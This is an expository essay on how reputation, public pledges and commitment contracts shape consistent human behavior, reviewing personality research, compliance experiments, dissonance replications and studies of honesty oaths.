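# Reputation, public commitment and the social enforcement of consistent behavior

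## What consistency is and how observers can produce it

People tend to act more consistently when others remember what they said and did and can penalize them for departing from it. Economists study this as reputation, political scientists as credibility, and psychologists as commitment. An example of a builder working on a kitchen can introduce the terms.

A builder offers to refit a kitchen for $10,000 and the homeowner accepts. Six weeks later he sends a bill for that amount or more, and the homeowner tells a neighbor and writes an online review. The homeowner, the neighbor and the review's readers are *observers*, people who learn of an act and may treat the actor differently because of it. What they remember, pass on or write down is the *record* of his past conduct. A stranger who reads the review forms expectations of the builder before meeting him, and those expectations are his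 *reputation*. His quote was a *public commitment*, a stated intention that somebody else knew of and could check. Others could hold him to the quote because he had told the homeowner, which would not be true of a private estimate.

*Social enforcement* happens when observers treat the builder in a way that leaves him worse off if he departs from his quote. He might also stick to the price just because he named it, a pull that psychologists call a *consistency effect*. If he advertises against rivals who pad their bills and then pads his own, he is guilty of *hypocrisy* as well as overcharging, because he condemns conduct that he engages in himself.

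### Three kinds of consistency

Consistency is agreement between two things, and people who argue about whether somebody is consistent often have different pairs in mind. A builder is consistent *between word and deed* if his bill matches his quote. He is consistent *over time* if he handles the same sort of job the same way in October as he did in March. He is consistent *across situations* if he is as honest with a client who cannot read a plan as with one who brings an architect.

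A person can be consistent over time, across people, or between word and deed without being consistent in the other ways. A builder who always charges every client a fifth more than he quoted is consistent over time and across clients, even though he breaks his word each time. Past customers can predict their final bill from his quote. Another builder always charges what he quoted, but he sets each quote by how expensive the client's car looks, so his prices vary from client to client.

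The philosopher John Doris uses "consistency" for similar behavior across widely varying situations and "stability" for similar behavior over repeated trials of a similar situation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). In the encyclopedia's example, a person whose temperance is stable eats moderately each time she goes to a restaurant. To be consistent, she must also be moderate at home, in airports, with friends, alone, and in drink and sex. Doris accepts that most people have narrow, stable traits like moderation in restaurants, but he doubts that most have the broad traits that the words "honest" and "compassionate" seem to imply.

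Observers also need different records to check each of the three kinds of consistency. They need both the quote and the bill to catch a builder breaking a quote, and dated reports from earlier customers to notice that his standards have slipped since last year. To find out whether he is honest across situations, observers from separate parts of his life have to pool what they know, and his customers, suppliers and former business partners seldom talk to one another. Cross-situational consistency is therefore the hardest of the three to enforce, and it is also the kind that people show least.

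### Mischel's challenge

The evidence for that was already old when it caused a dispute. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of 8,000 schoolchildren. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, a paper on decisions for minimally conscious patients, reports that children who readily inflated their scores on a written test did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. Theodore Newcomb then followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at table, to find out whether a boy who was outgoing in one situation was outgoing in the others. The average correlation was about 0.14, where 0 means that conduct in one situation is no guide to conduct in another and 1 means that it is a perfect guide. Mischel (2004) reports in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that Newcomb was shocked by the result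 and ended up changing fields.

The psychologist Walter Mischel gathered findings like these in his 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, and argued that psychologists were wrong to look for personality in behavior that stays the same across situations. Correlations between people's behavior in one situation and another, or between their personality scores and their behavior, seldom exceeded 0.30. Yet people seem predictable to those who know them. Mischel called this contradiction the personality paradox, and psychologists argued about it for some twenty years.

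Defenders of personality first disputed that a correlation of 0.30 or 0.40 is small. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the personality psychologist David Funder, a correlation of 0.40 allows a correct forecast about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same conversion turns 0.30 into 65 percent. Situations predict behavior no better. A large review that Funder cites found that the typical effect of a situation on behavior in social psychology experiments was a correlation of 0.21, and even the effects in the famous experiments on obedience and on bystanders who fail to help are around 0.40.

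The other defense was that averages are far steadier than single acts. If conduct in any one situation correlates at *r* with conduct in any other, then a person's average over *n* situations correlates with their average over another *n* situations at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 and his 21 situations, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.77. The formula is idealized because it treats all situations as interchangeable, but the general lesson has held up. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes on this basis that both camps are right, since traits predict poorly what someone does at a given moment but predict very well how they act over long stretches.

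That is reassuring for people choosing a roommate or an employee, since they care about long-run behavior. It helps the homeowner much less. She will hire this builder once, and traits are poor predictors of a single act, such as whether he keeps to this quote.

Mischel's own answer to the paradox is more directly relevant to reputation. In a study of college students, he and Philip Peake found that behavior varied a good deal from one type of situation to another but was stable within each type. The students' sense of how consistent they were was related to their stability within types but not to their variation between types. Observers plausibly make the same mistake, because most of them meet a person in only one type of situation, as the builder's customers do. That would need its own evidence, since the finding concerns how people see themselves.

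A second study, again at a summer camp, showed that the variation itself has a pattern. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report that observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child, and recorded how each one behaved in five situations: when a peer teased or provoked them, when a peer made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers built a profile of each child by comparing the child's behavior with the norm for each situation, then checked whether a separate sample of occasions produced the same profile. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning and less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, while Child 28's correlated at 0.49. These two children are illustrations,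 and Mischel and Shoda grant that some of the variation is noise. Still, the finding suggests that a good description of a person has the form "if this, then that". The builder's bill, for example, might match the quote if the client has an architect and exceed it if not.

A review from a client who had an architect would then be accurate but would mislead a client who has none. More generally, a record from one type of situation is good evidence about behavior in that type, but observers who apply it to another type are relying on the consistency across situations that Mischel found to be weak.

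These psychologists' correlations measure *relative* consistency, meaning whether the people who are most honest in one setting are also the most honest in the next. Funder's example is talkativeness. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at the motor vehicle office, but the biggest talker at the party is probably also the biggest talker in the queue. A homeowner cares about *absolute* consistency, because she wants the bill to equal the quote wherever her builder ranks. Absolute consistency can rise while relative consistency falls. If every builder in a town kept every quote, they could not be ranked by honesty, and the correlation with their honesty in other settings would vanish even though their conduct was at its most reliable.

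*Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* defines "strong situations" as those in which norms, conventions or rituals restrict individual differences, so that very few people deviate. Reliable behavior therefore need not come from a person's character. Observers can turn a weak situation into a strong one by punishing a broken quote, and if the same punishment follows in every setting, people have the same reason to keep their quotes in each.

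### What social enforcement needs

Observers can only do this under certain conditions. There are four, and the builder can escape if any one of them fails.

For reputation to keep someone consistent, observers must be able to identify him. A business owner who can close his firm and open another under a new name can leave his bad reviews behind.

Observers need a record of past behavior. A homeowner who overpays a builder and tells no one leaves the next customer as ignorant as she was. She may keep quiet because writing a complaint takes time and the builder might respond with a nasty account of her.

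Observers must act on the record. A town may know that a builder pads his bills and still hire him because he is cheap or the only one free before Christmas. Acting on the record usually leaves observers worse off too, if only because the next-best builder charges more, and observers who won't accept that loss pose no threat.

Finally, the builder must have something to lose. Most obviously this could be future customers, but it could also be his neighbors' good opinion or a deposit. A builder who retires and leaves town after this kitchen has little to fear from a bad review.

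Enforcement also varies in strength. A builder who is a little hard to trace, with patchy reviews and half-attentive customers, faces a weak penalty for padding the bill. Whether it deters him depends on how much he would gain.

### Three ways it can work

Suppose all four conditions hold and nearly every builder in town keeps his quotes. That could have come about in three different ways.

The penalty may work through *deterrence*. Each builder works out, or just senses, that charging an extra $2,000 today would lose him more than that in future work, so he doesn't charge it.

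People may also behave consistently because they have come to hold the standard as their own. A builder who began keeping to his quotes because his first employer would have sacked him otherwise may, twenty years later, find padding a bill distasteful. This is called *internalization*. Observers helped to form the standard, but keeping to it no longer depends on them.

Alternatively, no builder may have changed. Customers may have stopped hiring the builders who padded their bills, who then moved to other trades, leaving only those who would have kept their quotes anyway. This is *exclusion*, and it works even on people who never think ahead.

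A count of honest bills cannot distinguish deterrence, internalization and exclusion, but removing the observers can. If the review site goes offline for a month, deterred builders start to pad their bills, while builders who have internalized the standard do not. If the reviews worked by excluding padders, nothing changes at first, because the remaining builders were never responding to the reviews. Padding returns later, when padders find that they can get work again.

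Aristotle wrote that most people "avoid what is base because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful", a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He was observing rather than measuring, but modern experiments do show that expectations affect conduct. W. W. Norton's list of effect sizes gives a correlation of 0.33 for the finding that people behave as others expect them to, compared with the typical 0.21. People may live up to an expectation because they fear disappointing others or because they accept it as a description of themselves, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these motives. People also keep some promises that nobody could check, so enforcement cannot be the whole explanation of consistency.

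### Predictable, coherent and good

Observers reward conduct they can predict. A person can therefore earn a reputation for consistency without having coherent goals or behaving well.

Predictable conduct can defeat a person's own goals. A builder who underquotes and loses money on every job, and resolves each time to do better, is predictable. Coherent goals can also produce conduct that looks erratic. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar, answering Doris, argues that the consistency that matters for character is relative to a person's own values and plans, so someone may seem very inconsistent to outsiders while acting in a way that makes sense to them. A builder who charges his old teacher nothing and a property developer full price, and who walks off a job to look after his father, will get mixed reviews, but he may be following one settled view of what he owes to whom.

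Observers and the person they are watching can disagree even about whether two situations are the same. Mischel points out that we have no reason to expect similar conduct in two situations unless they mean the same thing to the person in them, and that being able to tell situations apart is generally an advantage. When the builder lifts the kitchen floor and finds rotten joists, he may feel that his quote was for a different job, while the homeowner may feel that it covered her kitchen whatever was under the floor. Written contracts often settle in advance who pays for hidden defects, partly so that the two sides will agree later on whether anyone broke their word.

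Behavior can be consistent without being good. Mischel's example is a man who is highly aggressive toward people over whom he has power and exceptionally friendly toward those who have power over him. His conduct is stable, and anyone who knows the pattern can predict it. Observers can also make people behave worse. In a 1969 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver attribute results like this to fear of embarrassment. Laboratory emergencies may exaggerate the effect, since a later study of 219 street-camera recordings of public aggression found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten cases, though about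 sixteen bystanders were present on average.

Some people want a reputation for harshness. A moneylender who pursues every late payer, even when the pursuit costs more than the debt, looks irrational on any single loan. But borrowers who know his record pay on time, so he seldom has to pursue anyone. His reputation meets all four conditions for social enforcement: his clients can identify him, they have a record of his conduct, they act on it, and he would lose something if a single act of mercy became known. Observers hold him to his threats just as they hold the builder to his quote.

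## Why an earlier act shapes a later one

The consistency effect can affect the homeowner as well as the builder. Suppose she accepts his $10,000 quote, and the next morning, before they have signed anything, he phones to say that he forgot to include the tiles and needs $10,800. She can still hire someone else, but she is more likely to agree than if he had asked for $10,800 at the start.

A woman agrees to buy a kitchen from a builder and believes she chose freely. They both remember her agreement. When he phones with a new price, she sees it as part of a matter she has already settled, and refusing now means going back on her word as well as turning down a kitchen. This makes refusing harder, and some people agree as a result. Psychologists disagree about why it is harder, and in particular about whether she would still find it harder to refuse if the builder had forgotten her first answer.

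To measure the consistency effect, experimenters need a comparison group that was never asked for a small favor first, because someone who grants a small favor may be an obliging person who would have granted a large one anyway. Experimenters decide at random who hears the small request, make the large request to everyone, and keep the people who refused the small favor in the count. The effect is the difference between the two groups' rates of agreement to the large request.

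### The classic experiments

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines while other people gave plainly wrong answers. Some students had first written their own judgment on paper, and some of those had signed the sheet and handed it in. Others had written it on an erasable pad and wiped it before anyone could read it. Students who had written nothing gave in to the group most often, those who had written on paper gave in least, and those who had used the erasable pad fell in between. Writing down a judgment therefore seems to commit people to it a little even when no one else sees it, and more firmly when a record survives.

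In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders for something trivial, such as displaying a tiny sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, ugly sign on their front lawn. Householders who had received the small request were much more likely to agree than those who had not. Starting with a small request to get agreement to a larger one is called the *foot-in-the-door* technique. Isenberg and Brauer recount in *Commitment and Consistency* that Freedman and Fraser thought the first yes changed people's attitude toward something in the situation, perhaps the cause or the idea of saying yes to strangers.

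The builder's phone call is an example of the *low-ball procedure*, in which the terms get worse after the other person has agreed. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1978 by inviting students to take part in an experiment that began at seven in the morning. Of the students who learned the start time only after agreeing, 18 of 34 complied, compared with 7 of 29 who were told at the outset.

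Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 low-ball studies. In the low-ball groups, 53.7 percent of people complied with the more demanding request, compared with 32.6 percent of people who heard only that request. These figures give larger studies more weight, but the gap is similar if every study counts equally, at about 22 percentage points instead of 21. Most of the studies took place outside the laboratory, with people who didn't know they were being studied. However, Burger and Caputo searched only published articles in English, so they may have missed studies that found no effect, and the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

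For low-balling to work, the rise in price has to be modest. In a 1989 experiment that Burger and Caputo describe, Wang and colleagues asked people for $2 for the American Cancer Society, and 26.3 percent of those who heard the full amount at once gave it. When the request started at $1.50 and then rose to $2, 40.5 percent gave the full amount. Only 18.9 percent did when it started at $1, and 10.8 percent when it started at 50 cents. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the percentages are rough, but other studies show the same pattern. In the five studies that raised the cost by half or more, low-balled people complied slightly less often than the rest. Those five included all four studies that found no benefit from low-balling. People may resent a large increase as a trick, or they may compare the new price with the old one and find the difference too large. The homeowner would probably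 accept another $800, but the builder would likely lose the job by calling to ask for $15,000.

### Three accounts of why going back is costly

According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done, and they try to get rid of it. The homeowner cannot undo her agreement, but she can decide that the kitchen is worth $10,800 after all. She should feel the discomfort even when she is alone in her car, provided that she remembers agreeing and believes she was free to refuse.

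Under Daryl Bem's theory of *self-perception*, the homeowner may feel no discomfort at all. People often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they have done. She recalls that she accepted the quote at once and infers that she must really want this kitchen. This too should happen even in private. The effect should be strongest when the first act was revealing, because a person learns little about herself from something that took no effort. It should carry over only to similar choices.

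James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma argued in 1971 that people mainly want to *look* consistent, which psychologists call *impression management* or self-presentation. On this view, the homeowner doesn't want the builder to think her fickle or cheap, and her private opinion of the kitchen need not change. If this is the only reason people act consistently, the pressure to be consistent should disappear when nobody who heard the first answer will learn of the second.

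Low-ball experiments, in which people agree to a request and then learn that the terms are worse, offer some evidence that saying yes aloud matters. In two experiments published in 2003, Burger and Cornelius had the requester interrupt some people before they could answer the initial request. These people may well have meant to say yes, but they agreed to the less favorable terms significantly less often than people who had said yes aloud. Among people who answered aloud, 39.7 percent complied in one experiment and 77.6 percent in the other, compared with 15.7 and 42.0 percent of those who heard only the less favorable terms.

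That fits impression management, but Burger and Caputo point out that saying something aloud may also strengthen a person's inner commitment to it. Another difficulty is that a person interrupted by the requester may not have made up their mind yet, and so would have no first decision to be consistent with.

Obligation to a particular person may also play a part. Burger and Petty found in two 1981 studies that the low-ball effect shrank or disappeared when a second requester announced the higher cost. The homeowner might therefore feel bound to the builder more than to the kitchen. But Isenberg and Brauer cite a 2016 meta-analysis of low-ball studies for nearly the opposite claim, that a new requester and a longer delay generally raise compliance. The low-ball effect itself looks solid for small increases, but these claims cannot both be true as general rules, and its cause is still unsettled.

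### Does free choice matter?

Most of the experimental support for dissonance comes from a design called *induced compliance*, in which an experimenter gets people to say something they don't believe and then asks what they believe. In a famous version from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another person that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. The explanation was that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, whereas a student who lied for $1 needs another reason and may find one by deciding that the task was fun.

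Later researchers varied freedom instead of money. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they could refuse and telling others to write. Only the students who felt free should need to justify the essay to themselves. In a 1983 experiment of this type, Croyle and Cooper had three groups of ten students write about banning alcohol on campus. They found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, compared with about 0.43 for a typical effect in social psychology.

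Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this experiment, with improvements, in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis, excluding, among others, those who had guessed the purpose. In nearly every laboratory the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Students read that a university committee already had arguments against the rise and now needed arguments in favor. The experimenter simply told one group to begin, but told another that taking part was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A control group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees. Most students had rated the fee rise at least a week earlier, and all rated it right after writing.

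| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterward (1 to 9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Essay for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Essay on other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, by two points on a nine-point scale, but it had no effect on their opinions. The difference in attitude change was 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Two earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance had estimated the effect at 0.51 and 0.81, far above that range.

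Students who wrote an essay arguing for higher fees moved about half a point further toward the policy than students who wrote about something else. The effect was small, and on average the students who argued for higher fees remained firmly opposed, but it appeared whether or not the researchers excluded students who had refused or ignored the instructions. Earlier researchers had usually excluded such students, which can create an effect where there is none, because people who refuse to argue for higher fees tend to be the least likely to change their minds.

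Vaidis and colleagues consider the possibility that writing shifts opinion, with or without choice, because the clash between essay and opinion is enough to cause dissonance. In support, students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the control group, which self-perception theory gives no reason to expect. But if discomfort were driving the change, the most uncomfortable students should have moved furthest. Instead, among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted favored the policy less afterward. Vaidis and colleagues treat this result with caution because they had not designed the study to trace the role of feelings.

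A simpler explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise find some of them convincing. This is *self-persuasion*, and it fits both the finding that choice made no difference and the odd pattern of discomfort. If it is right, the essay result is little evidence about consistency, because the students were responding to arguments and not to having written something. Impression management fits less well, since the students typed their ratings into a computer while the experimenter kept at a distance, though they may have assumed that somebody would read them.

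### The critics and the reply

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free. These students rated their freedom at 4.44 on average, near the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If a moderate sense of freedom is enough to cause dissonance, both essay groups would have felt it and changed their opinions equally. Pauer and colleagues added that today's students are used to consent forms and may assume they can always refuse. They reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who wrote for the policy, those who felt freer also changed more.

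In reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) points to nine earlier studies that claimed support for dissonance theory even though their "low choice" groups felt even freer. It also notes that Pauer's finding is a correlation. A student with strong views about fees might both feel less free while writing the essay and be less likely to change their mind, without one causing the other. The first objection is more serious, because the replication cannot show what would happen if students felt they had no choice at all. Still, if dissonance depends on a sense of freedom, a two-point gap should have produced some difference, unless both groups had already passed a threshold. Dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether such a threshold exists.

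Critics also blamed the pandemic, nervous experimenters, overly long essays, and the short unrelated task that students did first. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this task should have affected both essay groups equally. They add that if such a minor task can eliminate dissonance, dissonance can hardly matter much in daily life, where people are almost always doing something beforehand.

Their strongest argument concerns the older studies. They collected 104 earlier experiments that used the essay task and manipulated choice. The median experiment had 13.5 people per condition, and none had the roughly 86 needed to reliably detect a typical social-psychology effect. None was preregistered, and only two had public data. Positive results from a hundred small studies are weak evidence if researchers tended to publish the positive ones.

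The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports evidence from outside the laboratory that military conscription does not lead people to justify their service, that fraternity hazing does not predict greater solidarity, and that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. The hazing evidence is the most relevant because fraternity members choose to join. Conscripts have no choice, so the traditional theory would predict little change in them anyway.

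The best evidence now suggests that free choice, which was supposed to turn an act into a commitment, makes little or no difference to how people's opinions follow their acts, at least in the design that Sleegers and colleagues tested. They do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one of its designs.

### Preaching first, then remembering

In *induced hypocrisy*, people argue for something they believe and then recall times they didn't live up to it, whereas in the essay studies they say something they don't believe. To get a student to recycle more, for example, researchers might have her record a speech in favor of recycling and then list the times she threw a bottle in the trash.

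Fried and Aronson found in 1995 that students who had done both parts were the most willing to volunteer for a recycling organization. The effect weakened when the experimenters gave students another explanation for their unease, which suggests that discomfort partly caused it. Isenberg and Brauer report that reminders of this sort often lead people to agree to requests that match their values, and that one such exercise had long-lasting effects on hostility toward Muslims and on blaming whole groups for the acts of a few.

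This research bears directly on consistency between word and deed. The person herself supplies an accurate record of her conduct, then brings her behavior into line with what she said. But the experimenter who makes the request has usually heard her speech, so a wish to look sincere could produce the same result. The 39-laboratory replication tested the essay design, not induced hypocrisy. The effect may therefore be real, but the failure in a neighboring part of the field is a reason to test it on a similar scale.

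### When good deeds lead to more good deeds

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 comparisons, involving 31,242 people, between those who had performed, recalled or imagined a good deed and those who had not. On average, the good deed made no difference to what people did next. If one act committed people to similar ones, the first group should have been more likely to do good afterwards.

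That average combines studies that found consistency with studies that found *moral licensing*, in which a good deed seems to give people permission to behave worse. One proposed explanation is that a good deed earns moral credit, so a person can then behave badly and still feel decent. Another is that the deed serves as a credential that makes a doubtful act look innocent. In the best-known experiment, from 2001, Monin and Miller let participants reject openly prejudiced statements and found that they were then more willing to favor a white or male candidate for a hypothetical job. A later replication with 3,286 people found a much smaller effect, 0.15 standard deviations instead of 0.87.

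Ferguson and colleagues found reliable consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked people for help, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which is moderate for social psychology. In other designs that measured a later good deed, the effect was 0.03. Licensing appeared only when researchers measured later bad behavior, such as cheating, and had an effect of 0.25. Statistical corrections for missing studies reduced that to nearly zero, so licensing may be very weak. The same corrections did not shrink the foot-in-the-door effect, but those studies were small, with a median of 74 people, and Ferguson and colleagues found no unpublished ones to compare them with. The foot-in-the-door effect probably exists but may be smaller than published.

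The pattern for bad deeds is also uneven. Across another 132 comparisons, people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were somewhat more likely to do something good afterward (an effect of 0.27 standard deviations), but they were not reliably more likely to do something else bad. So a single lapse does not seem to commit people to more bad behavior.

The foot-in-the-door is distinctive in that both requests ask for help and the second is larger than the first. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that these features matter but could not test them. They did test the usual explanation, self-perception, and found little support for it. If it were right, consistency should have been stronger when the first act was real rather than imagined, and when both acts belonged to the same area of life. Neither factor made a difference once they allowed for other differences between studies. Their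 measures were rough, though, because they counted any real act as effortful, even one as easy as signing a petition.

They also checked whether it mattered if the same people appeared to witness both acts. The average effect was close to zero in both cases. This is a weak test of impression management, because it mixes licensing with consistency and only 28 comparisons used separate audiences. Single experiments disagree. Kristofferson and colleagues found in 2014 that a good deed done in private led to more good deeds, while one done in public led to fewer. A simple wish to look consistent would produce the reverse. Greene and Low, in the same year, found licensing only when people believed that nobody would see the later misdeed. Using separate audiences also doesn't make the second act private. In a foot-in-the-door study, even when the second requester is a stranger who knows nothing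 of the first favor, the participant still has to answer that person at the door.

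## Public pledges and money at stake

In the foot-in-the-door and low-ball experiments, people had little to lose by going back on an earlier yes. Someone who doubts her own resolve can give herself more to lose by telling other people what she intends to do, or by signing a *commitment contract*, an agreement to lose money or something else of value if she misses her goal.

### Why a sincere plan fails on the day

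Suppose the homeowner wants to insulate her attic. The work will cost her 10 units of effort today and save her 15 units in heating bills later. Like many people, she gives less weight to whatever comes later, and she counts any later payoff at 0.6 of its size. This morning the job is worth

0.6 × 15 − 10 = 9 − 10 = −1,

so she puts it off.

A week ago she wanted to do the job. The effort and the savings were both in the future, so she counted each at 0.6 of its full value, and the job was worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3. Tonight she will plan to do it tomorrow, and tomorrow she will put it off again. Economists call this extra weight on the present *present bias*. It makes her inconsistent over time and keeps her actions from matching her words, even though she never lied about her intentions.

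Now suppose she gives a friend a deposit worth 2 units, which the friend keeps unless the insulation is in by tonight. The job still leaves her 1 unit worse off by this morning's reckoning, but putting it off costs her 2 at once. She does the job and gets her deposit back. Any stake above 1 would have tipped the choice. In general, a person who counts later payoffs at *β* acts if the stake is larger than

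*c* − *βb*,

where *c* is the cost today and *b* is the later benefit. This assumes that the loss falls at once. If the friend collects only next month, the homeowner counts that loss at 0.6 as well, and she needs a stake above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

Her neighbor has the same attic but counts later payoffs at 0.4. The job is worth 6 − 10 = −4 to him, so he needs a stake above 4.

| Stake, lost at once | Homeowner (0.6) | Neighbor (0.4) |
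|---|---|---|
| None | Puts the job off | Puts the job off |
| 2 | Does the job, keeps the deposit | Puts the job off, loses 2 |
| 5 | Does the job, keeps the deposit | Does the job, keeps the deposit |

A stake of 2 leaves the neighbor worse off than no stake, because he loses his deposit and his attic is still cold. He may sign up anyway if he underestimates his present bias and thinks he is like the homeowner. A stake of 5 would have worked, but large stakes carry a different risk. If the homeowner wakes up with a fever and the burden of the work is 20, its net value is 9 − 20 = −11, and she will give up 5 rather than climb the ladder. Someone who expects mornings like that has a good reason not to sign up.

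### Standing as a stake

A public pledge can replace the deposit for anyone who cares what other people think. If the homeowner tells her neighbors that she will insulate the attic and then doesn't, those who notice will think less of her. Her stake is roughly that loss of standing multiplied by the chance that anyone notices. If she counts looking feeble in front of the neighbors as a loss of 10 and there is a one-in-five chance that somebody notices, her stake is 2. If the chance is one in twenty, her stake is 0.5, which is too small to get her to do the work.

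Delay weakens a pledge further. Neighbors tend to ask about it weeks later, and she gives that embarrassment a weight of 0.6, as she does everything that comes later. A pledge equivalent to a stake of 1.5 therefore counts for only 0.9 in her decision this morning, which is too little.

If pledges work this way, they should have the most effect when the conduct leaves evidence that others can see and the person pledging cares what those people think. They should have no effect when nobody can check whether the pledge was kept.

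### Saving energy and turning out to vote

Utility meters make it possible to check whether people who promise to save energy do so. In the 1970s the psychologist Michael Pallak and his colleagues interviewed homeowners in Iowa and asked them to try to use less energy. *Commitment and Energy Conservation* (Pallak, Cook and Sullivan, 1980) reports that they randomly divided 212 homeowners into three groups. One group agreed to save energy and to have their names published with the results, another agreed to save energy but stayed anonymous, and a control group made no commitment. Gas and electricity use grew more slowly in the households that expected their names to be published than in either of the other groups. Only 7 homeowners refused to take part and 3 more refused to sign a release form, so the result does not come from a few enthusiasts.

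The most useful comparison is with the anonymous group, because those households had also talked to an interviewer and agreed to try to save energy. The main difference was whether other people would learn who they were. *Commitment and Voluntary Energy Conservation*, a 1976 paper on this work, compared meter readings for the month after the interview. *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* (Dickerson et al., 1992) reports that public commitment reduced energy use for six months or more.

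The threat of losing standing explains the households' energy savings in the first month better than in the sixth, when they had little reason to think anyone was still watching. By then they may have got used to a cooler house or come to think of themselves as people who save energy. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describe Pallak's work as showing that people use less energy once they pay attention to it. If that is right, the prospect of publicity may have mattered because it made people look at the thermostat.

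A bigger stake does not reliably produce a bigger effect, either. Shippee and Gregory (1982), in *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation*, studied small firms in Jackson, Michigan. CBSM's *The Effect of Mild and Strong Public Commitments on Energy Conservation*, a summary on a website about behavior-change programs, describes three groups, all of which received advice and an energy audit. Newspaper advertisements named some firms as participants in a conservation program, named others and reported their energy savings, and left out the rest. The firms that had only their names published saved more than those whose savings were published too, even though publishing the savings gave observers a much better record. With 23 firms split among three groups, one or two unusual firms could have produced that result. It is also possible that a firm whose first published figure was poor gave up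 because it had already lost the standing it was trying to protect.

Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, combined the results of the environmental experiments that asked people for a commitment. They conclude that commitments change behavior in both the short and the long term, especially compared with groups that received nothing. Households that make a pledge often get a visit and advice too, so some of that difference may not come from the pledge itself. They also say that researchers do not yet understand why commitments work.

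Voting pledges have a smaller but well-measured effect. Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the Walk?*, ran a field experiment with young Americans before the 2016 election. Turnout was 3.7 percentage points higher among those asked to pledge to vote than among those who received standard campaign reminders. Among people who had never voted before, the gap was 5.6 points. Election records in the United States show who voted, so a broken pledge could be discovered, but hardly anyone checks. Most of these voters must have had little at stake, though that may have been enough because voting took perhaps an hour.

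### Oaths of honesty

Since 2015, everyone who works in the Dutch financial sector has had to swear to put the interests of clients and society above their own. Experiments on such oaths usually ask participants to sign a promise of honesty and then give them a chance to lie for money.

*Committed (dis)honesty* (2024), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 445 effects from 121 articles, with 91,683 participants in 33 countries. Oaths and pledges to a norm of honesty raised honest behavior by 0.27 standard deviations, while commitment to other people lowered it by 0.17. A preprint of the review, *Committed Dishonesty* by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, had put the decrease at 0.22, using about half as many effects.

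"Commitment to other people" here usually means that participants worked with a partner, shared a reward, or learned that they belonged to the same group. It rarely means a promise. In one common task, two people roll a die in private, one after the other, and the experimenter pays them if their reports match. The partner is also an observer and gains from the lie, so a person who wants to look reliable to the partner has to deceive the experimenter. Some companies require two employees to approve each payment to prevent fraud, but this may give a dishonest employee an accomplice.

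Both estimates come from a literature with serious problems. In the preprint, oaths raised honesty by 0.32 standard deviations in published studies and by 0.08 in unpublished ones, though there were few unpublished studies and the second estimate is very uncertain. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined the quality of the wider field and judged its evidence untrustworthy. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, mention failed replications and evidence of fraudulent data, and say that field studies have found mixed or no support for the idea that such commitments increase honesty.

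They therefore ran seven new online studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico, and registered their plans in advance. An oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.79). If half of a group would otherwise have lied, the oath would lower that share to about 44 percent. Commitment to a partner had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.97 to 1.20). When people signed an oath and also had a partner, the oath's benefit nearly disappeared. The corrupting effect of partners may be weaker than the meta-analysis suggests, or weaker online, where a partner is a stranger.

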